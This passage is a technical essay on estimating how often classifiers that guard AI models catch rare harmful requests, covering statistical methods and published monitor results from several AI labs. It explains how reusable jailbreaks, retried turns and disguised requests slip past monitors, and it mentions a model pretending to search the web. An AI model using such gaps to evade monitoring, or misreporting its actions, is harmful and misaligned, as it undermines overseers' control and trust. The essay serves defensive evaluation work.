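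## Measuring recall when real positives almost never appear

Ordinary traffic contains enough harmless requests to measure a classifier's false positive rate but too few harmful ones to measure its recall, so developers usually measure recall on a test set they have built themselves. Even a precise estimate of recall on this test set can be a poor guide to how often the classifier flags harmful requests from real users.

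### What a test of 300 prompts can show

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 300 harmful prompts and it flags 285 of them. Its measured recall is 95%, but another 300 prompts from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval allows for this luck. It comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true recall in about 95% of repeated tests. The simplest formula is:

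recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of prompts)

Here it gives 92.5% to 97.5%. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which explains how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, warns that this formula is unreliable for proportions far from one half. One of the recommended alternatives is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

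Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. The interval is 91.9% to 96.9%, slightly lower than the simple formula gives.

If the classifier flags all 300 dangerous prompts in the test, the simple formula for a confidence interval gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the classifier is perfect. The rule of three gives a more realistic bound. If the classifier's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses nothing in n prompts is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. With 300 prompts and no misses, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%, and so that recall on this kind of prompt is at least about 99%. Showing with the same confidence that recall is at least 99.9% would take about 3,000 prompts without a miss.

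Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Suppose the developer wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten ways, and the classifier tends to catch or miss all ten versions together. The test then effectively contains closer to 30 independent prompts than 300. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 10%.

### Why the interval doesn't carry over

The interval allows only for chance in which prompts ended up in the test. It would apply to real harmful requests if the 300 prompts were a random sample of them, but nobody has a complete list of harmful requests to sample from. Recall in use depends on the mix of requests that attackers send:

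real recall = sum over all kinds of request of (share of real harmful requests × recall on that kind)

Suppose 270 of the 300 test prompts are plainly worded and 30 are disguised. The classifier flags 267 of the plain ones and 18 of the disguised ones, for a measured recall of 95%. If half of all real harmful requests were disguised in the same way, its real recall would be about 79%. If nine in ten were, it would be about 64%. Both figures are far outside the interval.

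A larger test in the same proportions would not help. With 30,000 prompts, the interval would shrink to about a quarter of a percentage point on either side of 95%, but real recall could still be 64%. If attackers use a disguise that is missing from the test, the test gives no upper bound on how often that disguise works.

### Auditing requests that the classifier passed

A company could instead look for misses in its own traffic. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) explain how this works for social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. People can estimate how many harmful items the system caught by checking a sample of those it flagged, but to estimate how many it missed, they have to label items it did not flag.

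The team tried this with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments. About 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic. At that rate, labeling a random sample of about 2,200 such comments is enough to estimate the share of misses to within a fifth of its true value. The plausible range of misses then puts recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

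In the worked example of a billion requests, the classifier misses 50 harmful requests, or about one in every 20 million it doesn't flag. A random audit of a million unflagged requests would have a 95% chance of containing none of them. By the rule of three, a clean audit would only cap the miss rate at three in a million, which allows up to 3,000 misses across the billion requests. Since the classifier caught 950 harmful requests, its recall could be as low as 24%.

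Showing that the miss rate is below one in 20 million would take about 60 million correctly labeled requests, none of them harmful. At one minute each, labeling them would take one person about 500 years of full-time work. Even then, the audit would probably fail to establish the bound. If the true rate were exactly one in 20 million, 60 million requests would contain three misses on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 5%.

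Estimating the miss rate itself takes even more labels. According to Liu, keeping the relative error within 20% requires roughly 100 positives. At a rate of one positive per 20 million requests, people would have to label two billion requests to find that many, twice as many as the example contains.

Language models have made labelling much cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that labels more than a million items a day. At that rate, 60 million labels would take about two months. Making the labels accurate enough would be harder, because they would have to be almost perfect.

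### Label mistakes at low base rates

A labeller can err by marking a harmless request as harmful or by overlooking a harmful one. The share of requests that the labeller marks as harmful is:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here r is the labeller's recall and f is their false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues point out that f matters far more when violations are rare. If 0.1% of items break a rule and labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes.

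The same labellers would produce about 60,000 false positives in an audit of 60 million unflagged requests, which would contain about three real misses. A company that trusted the labels would conclude that its classifier had missed a million harmful requests in a billion, when it had missed 50.

Epidemiologists adjust for imperfect tests with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which rearranges the formula:

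true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction works well when f is small compared with the measured rate, or when researchers know f very accurately. In this audit, f accounts for almost all of the measured rate. To estimate f with a standard error as small as the true miss rate, the company would need about 400 billion requests it already knew were harmless.

Having experts recheck the 60,000 apparent misses is much more practical. If the experts also made one mistake in a thousand, independently of the labellers, about 60 false positives would remain, and another round would remove nearly all of them. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. At Pinterest, false positives usually came close to breaking the rule. In an audit for weapons requests, many false positives would presumably be dual-use questions, and experts could keep disagreeing about those even after repeated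 checks.

Rechecking also can't recover harmful requests that the labeller marked as harmless. If the labeller recognised only half of them, the classifier would appear to miss half as many as it does. A language model used as the labeller is especially likely to have this problem if it was trained on the same synthetic examples as the classifier, because both may miss the same disguised requests.

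### Sampling by score band

An audit can find more misses if it concentrates on unflagged requests with relatively high scores. Auditors divide the traffic into bands by score, label a random sample from each band and scale up the results:

estimated misses = sum over all bands of (requests in band × misses found / requests labelled)

The table applies this to the worked example, with an invented distribution of the 50 misses and half a million labels.

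| Score band | Unflagged requests | Actual misses | Requests labelled | Misses found on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000,000 | 40 | 300,000 | 12 |
| Middle | 49,000,000 | 8 | 100,000 | 0.02 |
| Low | 949,499,050 | 2 | 100,000 | 0.0002 |

A typical audit would find about 12 misses in the top band and none in the others. It would estimate 40 misses in total and a recall of 96%, close to the true 95%. But the company doesn't know the actual number of misses, and it would probably also find none among its 100,000 labels in the low band if that band held several thousand. By the rule of three, the band could contain up to about 28,500 misses, in which case recall would be about 3%.

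Wei and colleagues stress that this kind of estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, even when the classifier that defines the bands is poor. That is of limited use when events are this rare. About one audit in 4,700 would find a miss in the low band and count it as roughly 9,500 misses, while the rest would count zero. The average would be the correct figure of two, but no single audit would come close to it.

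On the news comments, sampling by score band reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. The team recommends using bands with equal numbers of items and labeling a small pilot sample from each to find where misses are common enough to justify more labels. For a weapons classifier, the pilot samples would find no misses outside the top band, so they couldn't help the company decide how to divide its labels among the other bands.

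Label mistakes distort the estimate even more here than in a random audit. If labellers wrongly marked one in a thousand harmless requests as dangerous, the 100,000 labels in the low band would include 100 false misses, and scaling them up would add almost 950,000 misses to the estimate. But the mistakes are easier to correct, because the whole audit would produce only about 500 false positives, few enough for experts to examine each one closely.

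### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the idea by giving every request its own chance of selection. Each miss that the audit finds then counts in proportion to how unlikely the audit was to select it:

estimated miss rate = (1 / number of labels) × sum over misses found of (p / q)

Here p is the request's chance of selection in a plain random draw and q is its chance in the actual draw. A miss counts for one hundredth as much if the actual audit draw was 100 times as likely to select it as a random draw would have been.

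Liu shows that an item's best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the probability that it is harmful. If one request is 10,000 times as likely to be harmful as another, the audit should select it 100 times as often. Selecting it 10,000 times as often would leave too few labels for low-scoring requests, and any miss found among them would have a very large weight.

The method has worked well for less extreme problems. Over a year of daily use at Pinterest, it found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by number of views alone. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined it with bands to estimate how often deployed classifiers make mistakes. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels gave an estimate about as accurate as 900 random ones. In most of the paper's other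 examples, random sampling would have needed between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many labels to match the combination's accuracy.

These gains are small compared with what catastrophic categories require. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested classifiers that made mistakes on 0.4% to 19% of items. Even if Pinterest's elevenfold gain held when only one item in 20 million was a miss, finding 100 misses would still take about 180 million labels.

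Importance sampling relies on the score to show which requests are more likely to be harmful. If the score does this poorly, the method can do worse than random sampling, as it did on one of Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's medical data sets until they added bands. Relying too heavily on the score can also make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting items by the fourth power of their score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting them by the score itself.

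If a company updates the method from past audits that found nothing among low-scoring items, it may also estimate their probability of harm as zero and never sample them again. Liu recommends reserving a fixed share of labels for a plain random sample. If that share is one-fifth, no item can count for more than five times its weight in an ordinary random audit. This stops a single unexpected miss from dominating the estimate, but the random sample is still unlikely to contain one. In an audit of a million requests, the 200,000 random labels would contain an average of 0.01 misses.

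A company could guide the audit with scores from a slower, more capable model than the deployed classifier. Rescoring some old traffic with this model would reveal harmful requests that only the deployed classifier had scored low. A harmful request that both models score low would still be almost as unlikely to enter the audit as any harmless request.

### Capture-recapture with two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch already have marks. Epidemiologists use the same method to count cases that are missing from their records. With two sources, as *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out, the formula is:

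total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose the classifier flags 950 requests that experts confirm as harmful. Investigators who follow up user reports and outside tips find 100 harmful requests in the same traffic, and the classifier had flagged 95 of them. The estimated total is 950 × 100 / 95, or 1,000, so the classifier's estimated recall is 95%. The company gets this figure without labelling any random traffic.

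*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that corrects a small-sample bias, along with a formula for its variance. This version also puts the total at about 1,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 958 to 1,042, so recall would be between 91% and 99%.

The interval is valid only if the two sources are independent, meaning that the investigators are no more likely to find a request that the classifier flagged than one it missed. In practice they may well start from accounts that the classifier had already flagged. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure dependence with an odds ratio. In this example, it compares the investigators' odds of finding a request that the classifier flagged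 with their odds of finding one that it missed. The number that both sources missed is:

missed by both = odds ratio × (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

The classifier alone found 855 requests, the investigators alone found 5, and both found 95.

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Estimated total | Classifier's recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (independent) | 45 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 450 | 1,405 | 68% |
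| 100 | 4,500 | 5,455 | 17% |

The three rows fit the observed counts equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes a similar problem with Norwegian records of deaths at work. When the police and the labour inspectorate know of such a death, the doctor who examines the body probably does too, so the official registers tend to contain the same cases.

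*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because an extra source is needed to assess the dependence between the others. A third detector would help an AI company in the same way, but the company would still need to make an assumption. Sun and colleagues show that, however many sources there are, the data alone don't determine how many cases all of them missed. They suggest choosing a plausible range for the dependence and reporting the resulting range of totals. A company that considered any odds ratio from 1 to 10 plausible would report a recall of 68% to 95%, before allowing for chance.

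Even detectors that work separately can be dependent, because some requests are harder for all of them. Suppose 900 harmful requests are careless and 100 are careful. Two detectors each catch 95% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, and within each group their catches are independent. Each detector finds 860 requests, and about 812 of these are the same. The formula estimates that there are 910 harmful requests, so each detector seems to have a recall of about 94%, when the true figure is 86%. The estimate is about 90 too low because it leaves out almost all the careful requests, which are probably the most dangerous.

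Doerfler and colleagues guarantee independence by making one of the sources a simple random sample. This works well for studying the return of breast cancer, because a random sample of 200 patients should include some cases. A random sample of a million requests from the worked example would contain one harmful request on average, and the classifier would probably have flagged it already. If it had not, that single request would add 1,000 to the estimated total.

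### Planting known requests in live traffic

A company can also write positive test requests, send them through ordinary-looking accounts, and count how many the system flags. Because it wrote the requests, it knows their labels and can calculate recall and a confidence interval as for any other test.

Planted requests test the whole system under real conditions, including traffic routing, the cascade and the response to a flag. They could reveal faults like the one in Anthropic's first bounty programme, where the system kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. The company can also plant requests in human review queues to measure how many the reviewers miss. The test accounts must look normal to the classifiers and the reviewers. The company should delete any harmful answers and exclude the planted requests from its other statistics.

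A small number of planted requests is enough to detect a sudden failure. Suppose a company plants 20 independent dangerous requests a day in a system that normally catches 95% of them. By chance, the system would miss five or more on about one day in 390. If a software fault cut recall to 50%, it would miss at least five on more than 99% of days. The company could raise an alarm at five misses and find most serious faults within a day.

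The same approach is a much weaker measure of recall on real attacks, because it assumes the planted requests resemble what attackers send. The company's own staff or models usually write them, so they can contain only disguises someone at the company has thought of. A new account with a single test request also lacks the weeks of earlier conversations that a real project would leave. Red teamers could make the test more realistic by planning a whole project and sending its requests over several weeks, but each project would then count as one observation rather than dozens.

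Planting is the only design described here that can include a request that every detector scores low, and somebody has to know how to write such a request. The sampling methods are very unlikely to select one, and capture-recapture can't count it without an assumption about how many cases both sources missed.

### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI has developed a way to estimate, before releasing a new model, how often it will misbehave. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5. It removed the last answer from each conversation, had Sol write a new one, and used automated graders to check the new answers against OpenAI's content rules.

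The simulation predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy. It also predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that prohibited mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 12 or 8.3. Errors were larger in the rarer categories, mostly by amounts that chance could explain, and OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may be less precise there.

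Earlier tests produced some much larger errors. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. For one kind, in which the model used a browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to reduce. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better where rates had changed substantially.

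These figures estimate how often the model gives unsafe answers, not the recall of the classifiers that are supposed to stop them. A model could rarely give unsafe answers while its classifier missed most of them, or the reverse. A company could measure recall by running its classifier on the simulated answers and counting how many of the unsafe ones it flagged. But this would only cover answers that the grader recognised as unsafe, so it wouldn't reveal the ones that both the grader and the classifier missed.

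The method is also unsuited to very rare requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That rate is five times that of the harmful requests in the worked example. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likelier and then correcting for this, but such a sample would have the same problem with low-scoring requests as any other audit.

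The conversations also come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and someone planning an attack could easily opt out. OpenAI sensibly presents the method as an addition to red teaming and targeted tests of rare risks.

### What a recall report should contain

A single recall figure can mislead readers even when it is calculated correctly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues object that the Act leaves open which metric to use, which data to test on and who decides the correct labels, so platforms could choose whatever makes them look best. A platform that used the keyword filter could report the filter's accuracy and omit its recall.

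A developer that reports the recall of a classifier for a catastrophic category should give readers at least the following information:

- Where the harmful examples came from, with separate results for natural, synthetic and red-team examples. Suppose 200 of 300 test prompts are requests that the same classifier flagged in real traffic, and the other 100 come from outside reports. If it flags all of the first group and 85 of the second, its overall recall is 95%, but only the 85% is informative.
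- The number of examples and the number flagged, such as "285 of 300". The report should also give the number of separate questions, authors or accounts behind the examples.
- A confidence interval, together with a description of the requests to which it applies. If the classifier missed nothing, the report should give the upper limit on the miss rate.
- Results for each subcategory and each kind of disguise. If the test had six subcategories of 50 prompts and all 15 misses fell in one of them, recall there would be 70%, with an interval of about 56% to 81%. A subcategory of 50 prompts with no misses could still have a miss rate of up to about 6%.
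- How people or models labelled the examples, and how often they disagreed. Where the estimate comes from an audit of live traffic, readers also need the sampling method, the number of labels in each score band and any assumption about dependence between detectors.
- The threshold used in the test, and whether the deployed system uses the same one.
- The false positive rate on real traffic at that threshold, with the dates and products it covers. Harmless prompts from a public benchmark are a poor substitute.

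## What deployed systems have shown

Companies have published results for several classifiers that guard deployed models, but the reports usually omit some details readers need, such as the number of test examples. Readers can sometimes work out the missing numbers from the published ones.

### A nuclear classifier built with the US government

In August 2025, Anthropic described a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. NNSA staff first spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level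 that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier.

Neither side could give the other its best test data, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's feedback and repeated the process. If the last round reused prompts from earlier rounds, the final results are probably a little too favourable.

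The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Anthropic doesn't give the counts, but the three percentages reveal the mix. Since every error was a miss, the misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts:

share of prompts that were harmful = 3.8% / 5.2% ≈ 73%

A test of 291 prompts would fit all three percentages if 212 were harmful and the classifier flagged 201 of them. The 95% interval for recall would then be about 91% to 97%. With 900 prompts in the same proportions, it would be about 93% to 96%.

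The test provides much less evidence about false alarms. The classifier made no mistakes on the 79 harmless prompts, but with so few, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%. If that rate were 1% and one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 100 would be correct. The test is therefore too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate discussions.

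The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing that news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second step, called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. Test prompts written before those events could not have included questions about them, so only live traffic was likely to reveal this problem.

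Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on live traffic, but gives no rate. In its one example of a correct flag, the classifier caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts without knowing it was running. This was an accidental version of planting known requests in live traffic. It showed the classifier worked outside the test environment, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red teamers sent or what share the classifier caught.

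NNSA's review makes the test labels more trustworthy, but the indicators may not cover a request that only someone with classified knowledge would recognise as dangerous.

### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a recall of 94.8% for the biology part of its monitor on GPT-5.6 and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The biology figure matches the nuclear figure by coincidence, because the two companies tested different classifiers on different subjects.

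In the monitor's two-tier cascade, topical classifiers pass conversations on to a reasoning model. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, the first tier combines classifiers that read the model's activations with an updated version of the classifiers OpenAI used on earlier models. A conversation goes to the reasoning model if any of these classifiers flags it.

OpenAI had subject experts validate its mix of real and synthetic test examples. It chose examples meant to be challenging, so the monitor may do better on plainly worded requests. But the real conversations can include only cases OpenAI had already detected, which could make the monitor look better than it is. The system card doesn't give the number of examples or separate results for each source, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval or tell which effect is larger.

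It does give separate results for checking the user's prompt and checking the model's answer:

| Subject | Recall of prompt check | Recall of answer check | Overall recall | Overall recall if misses were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is calculated as if the two checks missed examples independently. In biology, both would then miss 12.3% × 10.3%, or about 1.3%, of examples. The monitor missed 5.2%, about four times as many. In cybersecurity it missed 19.4%, compared with a calculated 5.1%. These comparisons assume, though OpenAI doesn't spell this out, that all the percentages refer to the same examples and that the overall figure counts an example as caught if either check flagged it.

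On the same assumptions, 1,000 test examples would divide as follows:

| Result | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both checks caught it | 826 | 741 |
| Only the prompt check caught it | 51 | 8 |
| Only the answer check caught it | 71 | 57 |
| Neither caught it | 52 | 194 |

In biology, the prompt check caught about half of the examples that the answer check missed. In cybersecurity it caught only 8 out of 202, so it barely improved recall. One likely reason is that both checks use the same two tiers. If the topical classifiers miss a conversation, or the reasoning model misapplies a rule, both checks can fail.

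The table also shows how badly capture-recapture can go wrong when detectors overlap like this. In live traffic, OpenAI would not see the 194 cybersecurity examples that both checks missed. If it assumed the checks were independent, it would estimate a total of 749 × 798 / 741, or about 807, instead of 1,000, and conclude that their combined recall was 99.9% when it was actually 80.6%. In biology, the estimate would be 99.5% instead of 94.8%.

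OpenAI also says that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Much of the newly blocked activity is probably borderline or harmless, so the increase doesn't mean that recall rose tenfold. If everything blocked were harmful, and users had sent the same amount of harmful material to the old and new models, the old safeguards could have caught no more than a tenth of that material. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

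### An outside test of the same model

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose researchers wrote the BioTIER prompts, reports a much lower figure in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best systems refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. The lower figure is surprising at first, because SecureBio's test also counts refusals by the model itself, whereas OpenAI's 94.8% covers only the monitor.

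One explanation is that the two organisations disagree about which requests to refuse. Marshall and colleagues would have models refuse 398 of their prompts for general users, including 149 on dual-use research. OpenAI's monitor blocks only answers that its own rules classify as high-risk. If those rules allowed about 120 of the 398 prompts, and the system answered those and refused 94.8% of the rest, it would refuse 66% overall. Because there are more than 120 dual-use prompts, a difference in policy could account for the whole gap. It probably doesn't, because OpenAI also restricts some dual-use laboratory help.

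The tests also count different things. SecureBio counts a prompt as refused if the system blocks it or if a panel of language models judges that the answer doesn't really address it. Any other answer counts against the system, even if it is general or harmless. OpenAI's monitor could therefore be correct to allow a vague answer to a dangerous question, while SecureBio would record the same answer as a failure to refuse. SecureBio has noted that the answers varied considerably in risk.

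Finally, SecureBio's experts wrote their prompts without starting from what OpenAI's systems had caught, so the prompts are more likely to expose a gap in OpenAI's rules or training data. But they reflect only one group's view of what is dangerous and include no jailbreaks, so 66% is no better than 94.8% as an estimate of recall on real attacks. SecureBio's test is still more useful for comparing companies, because every system gets the same prompts and no company chooses its own.

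According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the September model refused 82.9% of the restricted prompts on that test, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the permitted ones, down from 99%. On a set of 144 permitted prompts, mistaken refusals would rise from one or two to about seven.

### Narrowing Anthropic's biology classifier

Anthropic started from the opposite position with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the safeguards. After the launch, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

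In Anthropic's tests, the classifier version it announced in August cut biology fallbacks (switches to the less capable Opus 5) by about 85%. Users should see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. The classifier still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

The August announcement gives no recall figure for either version. Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Recall can't be inferred from the 85% reduction in fallbacks, because missing harmful requests would barely change that figure if they are rare. Suppose the old classifier caused a million fallbacks, 100 of them for harmful requests, and the new one caused 150,000 while still catching all 100. If the new one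 had missed 50 of those harmful requests, the reduction would have been 85.005% instead of 85%.

Even if recall stayed the same, most fallbacks would still be mistakes. Cutting fallbacks by 85% makes each remaining one at most 6.7 times as likely to be correct, which in this example would raise precision from one in 10,000 to one in 1,500.

Any loss of recall would probably affect disguised requests most. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology also blocks a weapons project presented as vaccine research, but a narrower one has to distinguish that project from real vaccine research. Anthropic reduces this risk by continuing to block dual-use work, but someone could still try to disguise a dangerous request as one of the newly permitted ones.

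SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) provides some outside evidence from a related system, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of permitted prompts Opus 5.5 answered rose by about 19 percentage points, while the share of restricted prompts it refused barely changed. The table compares Opus 5.5 with the other systems.

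| System | Restricted prompts refused | Permitted prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% |

The test results are good evidence that Anthropic could relax its rules without letting through many more plainly worded dangerous questions. Opus 5.5 answered about 28 more of the 144 permitted prompts. It still refused more than 40% of them, though some are deliberately borderline. The test has no jailbreaks, so it can't show whether the narrower rules made it easier to get disguised requests through.

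Published figures can also go out of date quickly. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the restricted prompts in early October and only about 80% a month later. SecureBio traced both this change and the one in Opus 5.5 to blocks outside the model. A recall figure in a system card describes the safeguards at the time of the test, which the company may change soon after launch.

### What happens after a miss

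The model may still refuse a harmful request that gets past the classifier. In OpenAI's tests without the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts. If the model and the monitor failed independently, and the monitor missed 5.2%, about three in 1,000 harmful requests would get past both.

A jailbreak can remove most of this benefit. OpenAI later tested its models on a fixed set of attacks, without the safeguards it uses in production. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the attacks in the most severe biology category. Even if the monitor still missed only 5.2% of the rest, about 47 in 1,000 attacks would get past both layers. This test is unusually hard for that model, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to jailbreak its earlier systems.

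GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same attacks, which would cut the figure to about one in 1,000. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the improvement does not come only from memorising known attacks. Both estimates assume that the monitor performs as well against jailbreaks as it did on its own test set.

A classifier can also block dangerous requests that the model fails to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent receives requests to get around the safety screening of DNA orders. With the biology classifiers turned off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. With the full production safeguards, every version refused every request.

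Someone testing only the complete system would have seen a perfect score and missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio points out that the model's own refusals still matter, because an attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users.

### How many requests an attacker needs

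Both companies accept some misses partly because they expect an attacker to need many useful answers. If the classifier has recall r on each request, and its misses are independent, then:

chance of at least one flag in n requests = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for several levels of recall.

| Recall on each request | 10 requests | 50 requests | 100 requests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
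| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |

On these assumptions, even a classifier with a recall of only 5% has a 92% chance of flagging at least one request in a long project of 50. This is a strong reason to keep using a classifier that misses most disguised requests.

But a classifier can detect a project without stopping it. Suppose it blocks 95% of an attacker's requests and nothing else happens when it does. The attacker would need an average of 20 attempts for each answer, or 200 for ten answers. That would be tedious by hand, but a computer program could do it easily.

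For cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns if each one needs a separate jailbreak. That is true if one failure forces the attacker to start again. If the attacker can retry just the failed turn, effort rises only in proportion to the number of turns. The argument therefore depends on what OpenAI does after it flags a turn.

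It also depends on misses being independent, which they aren't if one jailbreak works repeatedly. Suppose one attacker in ten has a jailbreak that always gets past the classifier, and the classifier has a 95% chance of catching each request from the other nine. Average recall is then 85.5%. With that average, the formula gives an attacker about a one in 240 million chance of sending ten requests without being flagged. The real chance is one in ten, and it stays the same for 100 requests because the jailbreak works every time.

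The company may still detect someone who uses a less reliable jailbreak. If the classifier catches 1% of the requests that use it, the company has a 10% chance of flagging at least one request in ten and a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100. Long projects are therefore still easier to detect than short ones, but much harder to detect than one would expect from the average recall.

Reusable jailbreaks also undermine Sharma and colleagues' estimate that safeguards would leave an attacker only about a 7% chance of completing a ten-step project. The 7% assumes that success in getting detail on one step says nothing about the next. Suppose instead that 60% of attackers have a method that gets full detail every time, and the other 40% never get more than half. The average quality of the answers is the same. But with the team's success rates of 95% for a step with a fully detailed answer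 and 50% for one with a half-detailed answer, the chance of completing the project is now:

0.6 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 36%

This is five times the original estimate. It is an extreme case, since a real jailbreak may work well on some steps and badly on others.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks for this reason, although the UK AI Security Institute kept finding them in GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is better. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks that would get the model to do prohibited work without reducing its abilities, and OpenAI reports that they found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added further safeguards in response. Those searches had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, so an outsider would probably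 have had more difficulty.

OpenAI also now takes narrow jailbreaks more seriously. For GPT-5.6, it said it was relatively unconcerned about jailbreaks that work on only one cybersecurity task. For GPT-6 Astra, it still prioritizes reusable attacks but also tracks single-task failures that enable an important step towards severe harm. The change is sensible because a capable attacker may need help with only one or two steps.

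### Reviewing accounts instead of requests

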